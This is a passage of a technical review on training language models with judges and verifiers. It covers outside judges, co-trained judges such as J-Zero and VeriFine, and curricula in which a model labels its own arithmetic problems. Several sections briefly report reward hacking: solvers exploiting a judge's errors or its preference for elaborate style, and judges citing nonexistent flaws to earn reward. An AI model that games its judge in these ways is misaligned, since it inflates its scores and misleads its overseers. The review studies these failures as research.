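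Outside data helped most where the outside model had a large lead. On MATH, DeepSeek-V3 was 11 to 15 points ahead of the solvers that had trained only on their own answers, and its data added an average of 1.16 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.35 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K it was less than three points ahead, and the average effects were +0.10 and −0.77 points, respectively.

Sun and colleagues conclude that timing hardly matters, because the best and worst schedules differed by only 0.46 to 2.17 points. That conclusion is fair for Phi-4-mini, but for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, early data added 4.32 points to self-improvement, about twice the 2.15 points that late data added. This may be because a task kept its outside answer in every later pass, so the solver practiced more on answers that arrived early. The derivation also assumes that only a small share of the data arrives in any one pass, but the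 early and late schedules deliver all of it at once.

### Restarting a stalled run

A direct test of the remedy would take two copies of a solver that has stopped improving on held-out problems and continue training them on the same tasks, one with the old judge and the other with a stronger one. A limited literature search found no such experiment.

Sun and colleagues' late schedule resembles it in timing, because the outside data arrived near the end of training, but the stronger model gave the solvers answers rather than verdicts. Compared with self-improvement alone, the schedule raised MATH scores by 0.75 and 2.15 points. On GSM8K, it raised Phi-4-mini's score by 0.37 points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 1.47.

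Other experiments, including Song and colleagues' run with a 72B judge, keep the same judge from the first round onward. In *J-Zero* (2026), a run with a frozen judge levelled off after three rounds. Neither experiment tested whether switching to a better judge would restart progress.

*VeriFine* (2026) describes a loop that refines the judge when progress stops. The solver is a model for embodied reasoning, the kind a robot needs to deal with its physical surroundings. The system tracks the solver's average improvement over its most recent updates, as measured by a separate judge that relies on human annotations. It also tracks how far changes in the training judge's scores depart from changes in this measured performance. Little improvement indicates a plateau, and a large discrepancy indicates that higher scores no longer mean better performance. The system then gathers cases with uncertain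 or inconsistent verdicts and uses them to refine the training judge. Because the loop improves the existing judge instead of bringing in a stronger one, even a good result would not show whether a stronger judge from outside can get a solver past a plateau.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a system tried to discover the hidden rule behind some data. When the system trained only on its own evidence, its accuracy barely changed and ended at about 54%. With independent checks on randomly chosen cases, its accuracy reached 99%. Those checks supplied new observations, which a fallible judge cannot guarantee.

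### The solver moves towards what the judge knows

A loop with an outside judge may eventually stop at a point that the judge determines. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to data.

In the one-dimensional case, the data follow y = θ*x plus noise, and the solver tries to estimate the true slope, θ*. The judge has an estimate of its own, θ_c. It accepts a data point if

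|y − θ_c x| ≤ r|x| + σ_c

where σ_c allows for noise and a smaller r makes the judge stricter. In each round, the solver generates data from its current estimate, the judge filters them, and the solver fits a new estimate to whatever remains. The judge never reveals θ_c and only accepts or rejects.

Yi and colleagues prove that the solver's expected distance from θ_c shrinks towards zero, as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The solver therefore ends up with the same error as the judge. A stricter judge makes the solver converge faster, but to the same point.

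Suppose the true value is 100, the judge's estimate is 96, and each round halves the gap between the solver's estimate and the judge's. The table gives the solver's error for three starting estimates, ignoring sampling noise.

| Solver's starting estimate | Error at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
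| 98 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 110 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 |

The first solver improves and levels off. The second was already better than the judge, so training makes it worse. The third comes close to the truth before moving on toward the judge's estimate, so its developer would do best to stop after two rounds. The developer couldn't learn this from the judge, because the solver's data agree with θ_c more closely in every round.

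In this model, the next estimate depends only on the current one and on the judge. A solver that has settled at one judge's estimate would therefore start moving again under a different judge, and it would improve if the new judge had a smaller error. This is the best theoretical argument for replacing the judge at a plateau. Language models may not behave so simply, because a solver whose answers have become less varied may no longer write the ones the new judge would prefer.

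An experiment by Yi and colleagues with images of handwritten digits supports the link between the judge's quality and the final result. They trained an image generator on 500 real images and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round, a verifier kept the 10% of images for each digit that it rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached an FID of 21.17. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, earlier plateaus or deterioration. Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to a lack of variety, because the generator began with few images and the verifier tended to reject the kinds that were hard to generate.

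They also ran 15 rounds with a small language model that summarised news articles. Its accuracy, measured by word overlap with reference summaries, rose and then levelled off. Selection used the same kind of comparison, so the experiment does not test a judge that lacks the correct answer.

In the regression model, the judge uses the same knowledge to check an answer as to produce one. But a language model can sometimes recognise a right answer that it would rarely have found itself, as the largest Qwen-2 model did with sudoku grids. A solver might therefore become better than its judge at solving problems, but only on problems where the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

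### A more accurate judge can teach more slowly

The judge that picks answers best is not always the best one to train with. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning with judges that give numerical scores. It measured each judge's accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs the judge ranks in the right order, and its score variance, which is how widely its scores spread across the answers the solver is likely to write.

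A judge that gives 0.51 to every right answer and 0.50 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly. But the two scores are so close that training has little reason to favour the right answers. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound that grows as

V^(−1/3)

where V is the average score variance at the start. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this bound rises by a factor of ten. They also prove, for a simplified solver, that a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slow while an almost completely inaccurate one produces fast improvement. The inaccurate judge in the proof gives a very high score to one good answer and misranks nearly everything else.

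In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to follow general instructions. They treated the scores from a high-quality scoring model as the true scores, and trained weaker judges to imitate that model using different mixtures of the solver's own answers and answers from other models. They also made a copy of the true scores with the same rankings but smaller differences. The table compares four of the seven judges, with all scores on the same scale.

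| Judge | Score variance | Accuracy on the solver's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the solver's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed scores improved the solver more slowly than less accurate judges did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect judges worked better than the true scores. Across the judges, the improvement in true score after one pass correlated at 0.83 with score variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the solver's answers. These correlations come from only seven judges, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so they do not show that accuracy is generally harmful.

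Accuracy matters more in longer runs. The true score levels off sooner with an imperfect judge and may then fall as the solver exploits the judge's errors. A perfectly accurate judge is optimal for choosing the best of several finished answers, whatever its score variance. A large gain in Song and colleagues' grid therefore does not guarantee fast reinforcement learning with the same judge.

The problem mainly affects judges that give graded scores. An error-free judge that only accepts or rejects gives scores that vary too little only when tasks are far too easy or far too hard for the solver. GRPO should also reduce the problem, because it divides by each group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.50 and 0.51 have the same effect as scores of 0 and 1.

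The best judge also depends on the solver. Razin and colleagues compared four public judges that scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on a standard benchmark, and different solvers improved most with different judges. In the table above, the judge that did better on other models' answers did worse on the solver's own answers. A developer choosing a stronger judge should therefore measure its accuracy and score variance on the solver's current answers.

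### The strongest model has no stronger judge

Song and colleagues point out that a stronger model cannot do the scoring when the solver is already at the frontier of current capabilities. The 72B solver is in this position in their grid. Its own judging adds 2.28 points, the 7B judge adds 1.04, and the 0.5B judge makes results worse. A somewhat weaker judge can therefore be better than no selection, but it helped less than the solver's own judging. In Jain's test, too, the weaker judge picked worse than the solver did.

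A developer in this position can try to get more out of the judge it has. Song and colleagues found that the same model gave quite different verdicts depending on how it was asked. For the 7B Qwen-1.5 model, the correlations between its scores under three methods of asking ranged from 0.18 to 0.39. Keeping only the answers that passed under every method improved selection for nearly all the models they tried.

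Asking the same question repeatedly is less promising. Across 64 verdicts on each answer, the larger models usually gave the same verdict almost every time, so a majority vote would seldom differ from the first verdict. Combining methods can remove mistakes that one method makes and another catches, but not mistakes that the model makes however the developer asks. Correcting those requires information from outside the model, such as from an exact checker or a human expert.

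### Self-improvement or transfer

When a solver improves with a stronger judge, some of the gain comes from the judge's knowledge. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes reporting two numbers for any self-improvement result, one for what the process amplified and one for what it imported.

One simple way to estimate them is to run the same experiment with the solver as its own judge. The gain in that control run is the amplified part, and any further gain with outside help is the imported part. Applied to the results above, this gives the following figures in percentage points:

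| Experiment | Amplified | Imported |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the 7B Qwen-2 model's GSM8K answers with a 72B judge | 1.97 | 3.33 |
| Training Phi-4-mini on MATH | 14.77 | 1.16 |
| Training Llama-3.2-3B on MATH | 13.14 | 3.35 |
| Training Phi-4-mini on GSM8K | 15.11 | 0.10 |
| Training Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K | 25.56 | −0.77 |

Most of the gain came from the stronger judge in the filtering test, but from the solver's own answers in the training experiments, even though the outside source supplied complete solutions there. The rows are not directly comparable, because one measures selection and the others measure accuracy on training problems. Some of the amplified gain may also come from better formatting, and the imported gains of less than a point are too small to interpret.

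Verdicts carry much less information than written solutions. Choosing one answer out of eight conveys at most three bits, the equivalent of answering three yes-or-no questions. A written solution can show the solver a method it has never used. A judge therefore transfers less information per task than distillation does, although small amounts can add up over thousands of tasks.

A solver that overtook its judge on held-out problems would be stronger evidence of self-improvement, because it could not have done so by matching the judge's performance. None of the experiments in this section shows that. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the solvers stayed below DeepSeek-V3 on both sets of problems, even though they had trained on those problems.

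For a developer with a small solver, accuracy gained from a stronger outside judge is as useful as accuracy gained any other way. The source of the gain matters more in forecasts of how far AI systems could improve themselves, because the strongest model has no better model to judge its work.

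## Training the judge alongside the model

A developer without a stronger judge can try to improve the existing one by training it along with the solver. But if one system supplies both the answers and the verdicts, it is unclear how the judge could learn anything it does not already know.

### Where new information comes from

In the babysitting example, the judge accepts answer E with its invented bonus. Training the judge on its own verdicts would only strengthen its preference for E. But the developer can copy a correct answer and add an invented bonus to the copy. The developer then knows that the original is better without relying on the judge's scores, so training the judge on that pair can correct its mistake.

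A judge can therefore improve if the labels on its training examples don't depend on its own scores. *J-Zero* uses pairs of answers whose ranking is supposed to follow from how the system produced them. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for judges of answers about images. Wu and Raghunathan let a copy of the judge see the correct solutions. *VeriFine* uses human experts, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) combines human grades with extra checking by the model.

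| Method | What the judge learns from | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| *J-Zero* | Pairs of answers produced in a better and a worse way | A ready-made scoring model, used as the first judge |
| Lin and colleagues | Answers paired with damaged copies, and voted labels | Images and questions |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Comments informed by the correct solution | Reference solutions and an answer key |
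| *VeriFine* | A scoring guide that experts help to correct | Human experts and a frontier model |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Graded proofs, then labels from extra checking | Expert grades |

Some of these labels come from computation rather than outside knowledge. An answer that took five times as much work is often better than a quick one, so it is labelled as the better answer, and a judge can learn to recognise the difference. The label is wrong whenever the extra work made the answer worse, so the developer has to test the assumption that more work improves answers.

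### Updating three models in turn

*J-Zero* adds a challenger, which is a model that writes new tasks for the solver. In the main experiments, the challenger and solver both started from Qwen3-4B-Base or the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model from the public Skywork-Reward series. Each iteration has three stages:

1. **Challenger.** The challenger writes tasks, the solver answers each one several times, and the judge scores the answers between 0 and 1. The challenger's reward is 1 minus the average score, minus a penalty for tasks that resemble others in the batch. A task with an average score of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.1 therefore earns 0.5.
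2. **Solver.** The updated challenger writes a larger pool of tasks. The system keeps those on which the judge's scores vary most and trains the solver on them with GRPO, using the scores as rewards.
3. **Judge.** The system builds pairs of answers to tasks it has set aside, and trains the judge to score the preferred answer higher.

The selection in the second stage matters because the challenger gets the most reward for tasks the solver fails completely, and the solver would learn nothing from them.

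Half of the judge's training examples are role pairs, in which the challenger and the solver answer the same task. The label favours the solver's answer because training has rewarded the solver for good answers but the challenger only for difficult tasks.

The other half are decomposition pairs. The challenger splits a task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer is labelled as better than the solver's direct answer. These pairs are meant to show the judge better answers than the solver can yet write in one go. With role pairs alone, the judge might learn to recognise only answers of the solver's current standard.

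For each pair, training reduces the following loss:

−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻))

J is the judge's raw score, x is the task, y⁺ is the preferred answer, and y⁻ is the other answer. The function σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 if the judge scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer two points lower. Pairs that the judge ranks wrongly therefore influence training the most.

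### What happens with a frozen judge

*J-Zero* tests whether training the judge matters by comparing the full method with versions that omit parts of it. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter solver's average scores on eleven benchmarks with checkable results and three with open-ended tasks, such as creative writing.

| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
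| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Judge trained on role pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Judge trained on decomposition pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The run with a frozen judge stayed close to the full run for three iterations and then levelled off. The full run was still improving when the experiment ended at the tenth iteration. R-Zero and G-Zero, two earlier methods that train a challenger and a solver but no judge, peaked at the second iteration.

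Even so, most of the improvement came without training the judge. With the judge frozen, the model gained 7.81 points on checkable tasks, 82% of the full run's 9.47-point gain, and 6.79 points on open-ended tasks, 60% of the full run's 11.23-point gain. Training the judge helped more on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key.

*J-Zero* attributes the plateau to the frozen judge, which could no longer tell good answers from bad ones. This is plausible and fits the theory that a solver moves towards its judge's level. However, the experiment does not compare the frozen judge's accuracy on early and late answers, and has no control run that uses the true answers. The judge also determines the challenger's reward and the choice of tasks. The challenger kept writing harder tasks in both runs, but the tasks differed, which may explain some of the difference between the runs.

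A second comparison used a 3-billion-parameter judge from the same series. With this judge frozen, the open-ended score was 19.58, compared with 16.37 with the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge, so the judge's size does not explain where progress stops. Training the smaller judge added 2.75 points on open-ended tasks but only 0.56 on checkable ones. The results have no error bars, and a half-point difference could easily be chance.

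### Testing the pair labels

The method depends on the system correctly ranking the two answers in each pair. To check the rankings, *J-Zero* had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers in both orders, excluding ties.

For role pairs, Claude agreed with the label 87.9% of the time at the start and about 66% later on, by which point the tasks had become so hard that neither model answered them well. For decomposition pairs, agreement was 21.1% in the first iteration and stayed below 50% through the third, because the solver answered the subtasks too poorly for the combined answer to be any better. Agreement then rose to between 70% and 80%.

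If Claude's verdicts were right, most of the early decomposition pairs trained the judge in the wrong direction. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, only about 54.5% of the labels in the first iteration were right, barely better than chance. This may be why training the judge made little difference in the first three iterations. A developer could hold back the decomposition pairs until an outside check shows they are reliable, though the comparison did not test this.

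The trained judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of scoring models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. The gain was larger, from 85.08% to 89.85%, on pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Those pairs matter for self-improvement because a solver can exploit a judge that rewards elaborate style. On pairs where the better answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy fell slightly, from 97.40% to 96.66%.

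### How far the J-Zero result extends

The experiments used solvers with at most 8 billion parameters, so they do not show what would happen with larger models. The results also varied widely between models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, improved by only 1.89 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones. The Qwen solvers improved much more, but they had not been instruction-tuned, so part of their gain may come from learning to respond in the expected way.

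*J-Zero* describes its method as using no outside data, but its judge was a scoring model that other developers had already trained on preference data. The judge was also twice the size of the 4-billion-parameter solver. The experiments do not show whether a solver and a judge that start from the same untrained model could improve together.

Qwen3.6-27B, from the same family as the main solvers, judged some of the open-ended benchmarks, and a Gemma model judged the rest. The 11.23-point gain is therefore a rise in judges' scores, not held-out accuracy. Benchmarks with checkable answers are better evidence of that. On AIME 2025, for example, the 4-billion-parameter solver's score rose from 6.67% to 15.83%. But the experimenters also used the benchmark averages to decide when to stop each run, which slightly favours every trained version.

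*J-Zero* did not run the reverse comparison, in which the judge keeps improving while the tasks stay equally difficult. A set of runs in *VeriFine* comes closer to it.

### Refining the judge when progress stalls

In its main experiment, *VeriFine* trains an 8-billion-parameter model to drive. The solver receives camera images and an instruction, writes out its reasoning and plans a path. The judge answers five yes-or-no questions:

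- Does the planned action match the instruction?
- Is the action safe?
- Does the reasoning rest on things visible in the scene?
- Does it cover everything relevant?
- Does it correctly explain how the scene affects the action?

The first two questions make up 60% of the score and the other three make up 40%. If the action doesn't match the instruction, the solver gets no credit for the first two questions. Claude Opus 5 answers the questions using a detailed scoring guide, but it takes about 21 seconds per case. A 2-billion-parameter model therefore learns to reproduce its answers and does the scoring during training, about 300 times faster.

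A separate reference judge measures the solver's progress by comparing its reasoning with reasoning that human experts have checked. Every 150 training steps, the system calculates two quantities:

average progress = (1/K) × (ΔP_t + ΔP_(t−1) + … + ΔP_(t−K+1))

G_t = |ΔR_t − ΔP_t|

ΔP is the change in the reference judge's score since the previous check, and ΔR is the change in the training judge's score. Low average progress and a large G are the two warning signs described earlier.

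*VeriFine* sets K to 4 and uses a threshold of 0.5. The average depends only on the first and last scores, so on a 100-point scale the system detects a plateau when the score rises by less than two points over 600 steps. Suppose the reference score rises from 64.0 to 65.1 over that period. The average is then 0.275, which is below the threshold. If the training judge's score rises by 2.0 at the last check while the reference score rises by 0.1, G is 1.9. Both values would indicate that the judge needs work.

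Experts then score a selection of difficult cases, and an AI agent revises the scoring guide to match their scores. When revisions stop helping, the agent shows the experts the remaining disagreements, and they can correct the guide or change their own scores. The system accepts a revision only if it improves agreement on the new cases without substantially reducing it on earlier ones. Over two rounds of case selection, the experts calibrated the judge on 612 scenarios.

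A fixed judge can become outdated quickly. Scores from the first version of the judge correlated at 0.72 with human scores on ordinary driving scenarios, but at only 0.07 on challenging scenarios that the improved solver had driven. The refined second version reached 0.74 on the challenging scenarios. The drop to 0.07 probably exaggerates the usual decline, because the system looked for cases where the judge and the experts disagreed.

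### Better judges with the same mixture of tasks

The table shows the reference judge's scores for solvers trained with each version of the judge. In one set of runs, the system chose training scenarios at random from a fixed pool. In the other, the judge helped find scenarios that exposed the solver's weaknesses.

| Training judge | Random scenarios | Scenarios chosen with the judge |
|---|---|---|
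| None (before training) | 60.56 | 60.56 |
| First version | 58.71 | 67.30 |
| Second version | 65.32 | 70.59 |
| Third version | 68.53 | 71.61 |

The runs with randomly selected scenarios come closest to testing a better judge without harder tasks. In these runs, the solver scored 9.82 points higher with the third version of the judge than with the first, which is good evidence that improving the judge can help by itself. With the first version, the solver ended up worse than before training.

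Choosing scenarios with the judge added 8.59 points in the first round, 5.27 in the second and 3.08 in the third. The solver depended less on specially chosen tasks as the judge improved.

Every solver started from the same original model and trained for the same number of steps, so the table compares how well the three judges train the same starting model. The runs did not test whether a better judge can restart a stalled solver. With chosen scenarios, the gains also shrank each round, from 6.74 points to 3.29 to 1.02.

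The reference judge is itself a model. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 examples scored by Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so it and the training judge may share some of Claude's preferences. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.82, which is good but leaves room for judge exploitation. A more objective measure, the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took, fell only from 2.139 to 2.117 metres, or about 1%. Training did not reward that distance directly, and a safe path can differ from the recorded one, but the solver's reasoning scores still improved far more than its driving did.

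### Learning to criticise from correct solutions

Wu and Raghunathan train a judge without human graders by using solutions that already exist. A model that can't find the mistake in a wrong solution can often find it with a correct solution to compare. Their method, self-trained verification, uses this difference as follows:

1. The solver attempts a math problem.
2. The judge, which sees only the problem and the attempt, writes a verdict and comments.
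3. A copy of the same model, which also sees the reference solution, calculates how likely it would be to write each word of those comments.
4. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the informed copy's. A further reward encourages correct verdicts.

After training, the judge works without reference solutions. Training it only to imitate the informed copy's comments brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a judge trained this way struggles once its own comments depart from the ones it imitated. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts helped only a little, because a verdict doesn't show where the mistake is.

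They tested the method in the revision loop described earlier, with Qwen3-8B as both solver and judge, on math problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. On problems it could sometimes solve, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained judge and 27.4% with the trained one. On science questions of similar difficulty, the method raised accuracy from 11.4% to 42.4%.

Training also helped smaller judges. With a trained 4-billion-parameter judge, the 8-billion-parameter solver reached 26.4% on the math problems, almost as high as with a trained judge of its own size. This is encouraging for developers who have no judge stronger than their solver, as long as correct solutions are available for training.

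### Restarting a converged solver

Wu and Raghunathan then used the trained judge to improve the solver. They began with the solver described earlier, which had stopped improving under ordinary training with an answer key. In the new training, the solver attempted a problem, received comments from the frozen judge and revised its work. The answer key still determined the reward, so the judge's mistakes could mislead the solver but could not lead to a reward for a wrong answer.

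The solver's first attempts improved even without a judge at test time. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on problems the original model sometimes solved, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems it had failed in all 32 attempts. Continuing the ordinary training for the same number of steps brought no gain. Each group had about 150 test problems, and Wu and Raghunathan removed those that closely resembled training problems.

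The table combines the two groups and compares several ways of continuing from the same converged solver.

| Further training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Practice at finishing half-written reference solutions | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Revision with the solver's own comments | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Revision with the trained judge's comments | 31.2% | 43.3% |

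Most of the improvement in first attempts did not require the trained judge. First attempts improved by 7.5 points with the trained judge and by 6.1 points when the solver commented on its own work without seeing a reference solution. The trained judge added 1.4 points on first attempts and 3.9 after revision.

This comparison comes close to the missing experiment, in which a stalled solver continues with either an old judge or a better one. Both versions used the same solver and problems but got their comments from different sources. The comparison shows that practice in revising can restart progress and that a better judge adds a smaller benefit. It does not test a better source of rewards, because both versions used the answer key for rewards.

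Wu and Raghunathan ran only one cycle, in which they trained the judge, froze it and then trained the solver. They propose repeating the cycle with the improved solver's mistakes, but the experiment doesn't show how long the gains would continue.

### Checking the judge's criticism

*DeepSeekMath-V2* trains a judge for mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough. The judge lists the problems in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first it learns from proofs graded by experts and is rewarded for matching their scores.

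A judge can earn this reward by giving a faulty proof the right score while listing problems that don't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore adds a second check, called meta-verification, which examines whether the judge's criticisms are sound. Training then rewards the judge for the quality of its criticism as well as the accuracy of its score. The second check also began with people annotating the quality of the judge's comments.

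As the solver improves, its proofs become harder to grade. *DeepSeekMath-V2* uses more computation to check them and trains the judge further on the resulting labels, without new human grades. The improved judge then helps train the solver, whose new proofs provide harder cases for the judge.

Checking a proof several times can catch more flaws, but it can also produce more false reports, so the reports need checking too. Suppose one reading of a faulty proof finds the flaw 30% of the time. If the readings are independent, eight of them will find it at least once 94% of the time. But if each reading of a sound proof has a 5% chance of reporting a false problem, eight readings will produce at least one false report 34% of the time. A second check can remove many of those false reports while keeping the reports of real flaws.

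The readings are unlikely to be fully independent, because Song and colleagues' larger models often repeated the same verdict. A flaw that the judge never detects would still get a wrong label, and the next judge would be trained on that label.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results on competition mathematics and calls the cycle sustainable, but the results alone do not show how much of the improvement came from retraining the judge. Wu and Raghunathan tried rewarding their judge for criticism that a second model approved, but this had little effect on the solver's revisions. They used GPT-5.2 as the second model because they did not have DeepSeek's, so this did not fully test the original method.

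### A judge's own gains also shrink

A judge can also reach a plateau during training. Lin and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to compare answers to questions about images. For open-ended questions, the model wrote one description and then another with details changed, such as the number or colour of objects. For short-answer questions, it answered each question 16 times, and the system paired the most frequent answer with a different one.

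The judge then compared the answers in each pair and explained its choice. The system kept the explanations only when the judge chose the expected answer whichever answer came first, and fine-tuned the judge on them. The table shows the judge's accuracy on two benchmarks of paired answers.

| Round | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 51.9% |
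| 2 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 53.8% | 53.9% |

Lin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 10% in the first round and 3% in each later round. The decline was uneven. On VL-RewardBench, the second round added as much as the first, and the third lowered the score. Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so the final judge is still weak on these benchmarks. Part of its early gain may come from learning to give a clear verdict.

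The filtering is one possible explanation for the slowdown. If the judge always prefers a particular kind of wrong answer, the system discards every pair that contains it, and the judge never learns from that mistake. *J-Zero* avoids this limit because its loss gives misranked pairs the most influence, but this also gives wrong labels a strong influence.

Voted labels produced better judges than the correct answers did, by about 9% on the relevant parts of the benchmarks. One reason is that the judge agreed with voted labels more often, so more examples passed the filter. When Lin and colleagues used equal numbers of examples, the advantage shrank but remained. They suggest that a judge can also pick the correct answer for a bad reason, such as its style. They did not train a solver, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better judge would train one more effectively.

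### Deciding whether to replace the judge

A retrained judge can improve on average while getting worse at spotting one kind of mistake, which a solver could then exploit. *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by choosing judges based on their weakest result. It tests each candidate on pairs of answers in which one has a single deliberate defect, such as missing content, an unsupported claim or irrelevant material.

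Suppose one judge spots these three kinds of defect 95%, 95% and 55% of the time, and another spots them 80%, 80% and 75% of the time. The first has the higher average, but the method selects the second because its lowest score is higher. A new judge can replace the current one only after a comparison on the same kinds of defect, using pairs set aside from the original selection.

Xu and colleagues also derive how much a better judge can improve the choice between two answers:

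gain = q × (a_new − a_old)

Here q is the share of pairs with exactly one adequate answer, and a is how often the judge picks the adequate answer from such a pair. If q is 30% and a rises from 60% to 80%, the share of adequate answers rises by six percentage points.

The system changes the judge's criteria and how it combines them, but doesn't train any model. With Qwen3-8B, other models rated the system's answers better than direct answers 59% of the time on average across six open-ended benchmarks. On three benchmarks with checkable answers, the average score rose from 36.06% to 38.48%. Most of the gain came from revising the current answer, and updating the judge added less.

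## Raising task difficulty when answers can be checked exactly

A judge that is reliable on easy problems may become unreliable on harder ones. An exact checker doesn't, because a program can check a 100-digit sum as reliably as a two-digit one. If a solver improves after its tasks get harder while the checking stays the same, the gain must come from the tasks.

### Teaching a model longer sums

Addition is the simplest case, because its difficulty is a single number, the count of digits. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a model with only 14 million parameters on two million sums of up to 16 digits, with correct answers. The model then taught itself longer sums in rounds:

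1. A program writes 50,000 sums that are one digit longer than before.
2. The current model answers them. Its answers become the labels, which means that training treats them as correct.
3. The model trains on the original sums and on all the sums it has labelled, with the newest batch making up half of the examples.

In this way the model learned to solve 100-digit sums with almost perfect accuracy, although nobody had given it the answer to any sum longer than 16 digits. The same method extended its copying from strings of 10 digits to strings of more than 120.

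The model produced the training labels, and some were wrong. Lee and colleagues used exact checking only to measure the result, counting an answer as right only if every character matched the correct answer. The reported gains are therefore in held-out accuracy, not in a judge's score.

The method depends on the model being able to solve problems slightly harder than those it was trained on. A model trained on sums of up to 16 digits also gets most 17-digit sums right, so most of its new labels are correct. The loop can't start without this ability. Lee and colleagues give the example of multiplication without written intermediate steps, where models do poorly on problems longer than those they have seen.

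The main experiments have no control run with the same amount of extra training on sums of the original lengths. They show that harder tasks can improve a solver far beyond its starting point, but not that a solver had stopped improving on the old tasks and resumed improving on the new ones.

### Filtering out bad labels

The 100-digit result used an easier form of addition. Lee and colleagues wrote the numbers backwards, with the units first, so that each digit of the answer depends on only two digits and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on every digit of both numbers. A model trained on sums of up to 10 digits in the usual order began to get worse after a few rounds of labelling its own data.

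Wrong answers were usually too short, because the model had dropped a digit or skipped a step. Lee and colleagues therefore compared each answer with the longest one in its batch and discarded it if it was shorter by more than a set amount. With this filter, the model was still more than 98% accurate on ordinary sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds. The filter doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it only makes sense for tasks where harder problems have longer answers.

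For a second filter, Lee and colleagues trained several copies of the model from different random starting points and kept a label only if most copies gave the same answer. When five copies multiplied five-digit numbers by six-digit numbers, they were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that at least four of them agreed on were right 93.3% of the time. This filter removes mistakes that differ from copy to copy, but not mistakes that most copies share.

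Multiplication needed both filters. After seven rounds without them, a model that started with five-digit numbers solved only 13.7% of six-digit multiplications. With both, it was almost perfect on six digits after seven rounds and on nine digits after 31.

The maze task was to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 30. The models started with correct solutions for paths of up to nine steps, and each round added one step. Without filtering, the labels got worse until performance collapsed. When the system kept only answers three copies of the model agreed on, the models learned to solve mazes with paths of up to 30 steps.

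Lee and colleagues also used mazes to compare agreement with an exact checker. These mazes have no loops, so a path is the shortest one if every step follows a real connection, no point appears twice and the path ends in the right place. Filtering with a program that checked the steps and the destination worked about as well as filtering by agreement. Checking only the steps was much more useful than checking only the destination. An answer key, like the destination check, doesn't check the steps.

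### How errors compound

Small error rates matter because each round trains on labels from the round before. Suppose a solver's accuracy on the next length is always 99% of the accuracy of the labels it trained on. Going from 16 digits to 100 takes 84 rounds, so accuracy would fall to about 43%. If each round preserved 99.9% of the accuracy instead, it would end at about 92%.

Real training is less regular than this, because a model can tolerate some wrong labels. Lee and colleagues added errors to the labels after the fifth and the twentieth round, then continued training for five more rounds. Accuracy held up until the errors reached a certain level, then crashed. That level was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Errors that resembled the model's own mistakes, such as dropped or off-by-one digits, did more damage than random numbers. One likely reason is that a model can learn a consistent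 mistake as a rule, while random numbers have no pattern to learn.

The model's accuracy on 19-digit sums it had labelled wrongly fell further in later rounds, because it kept training on the wrong answers. It could still learn longer sums while memorizing these mistakes as exceptions.

Lee and colleagues compared models with different accuracy on 11-digit sums, the first length the models had to label themselves. Models that scored below 98% got worse when they trained on more of their own labels.

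### Letting accuracy set the pace

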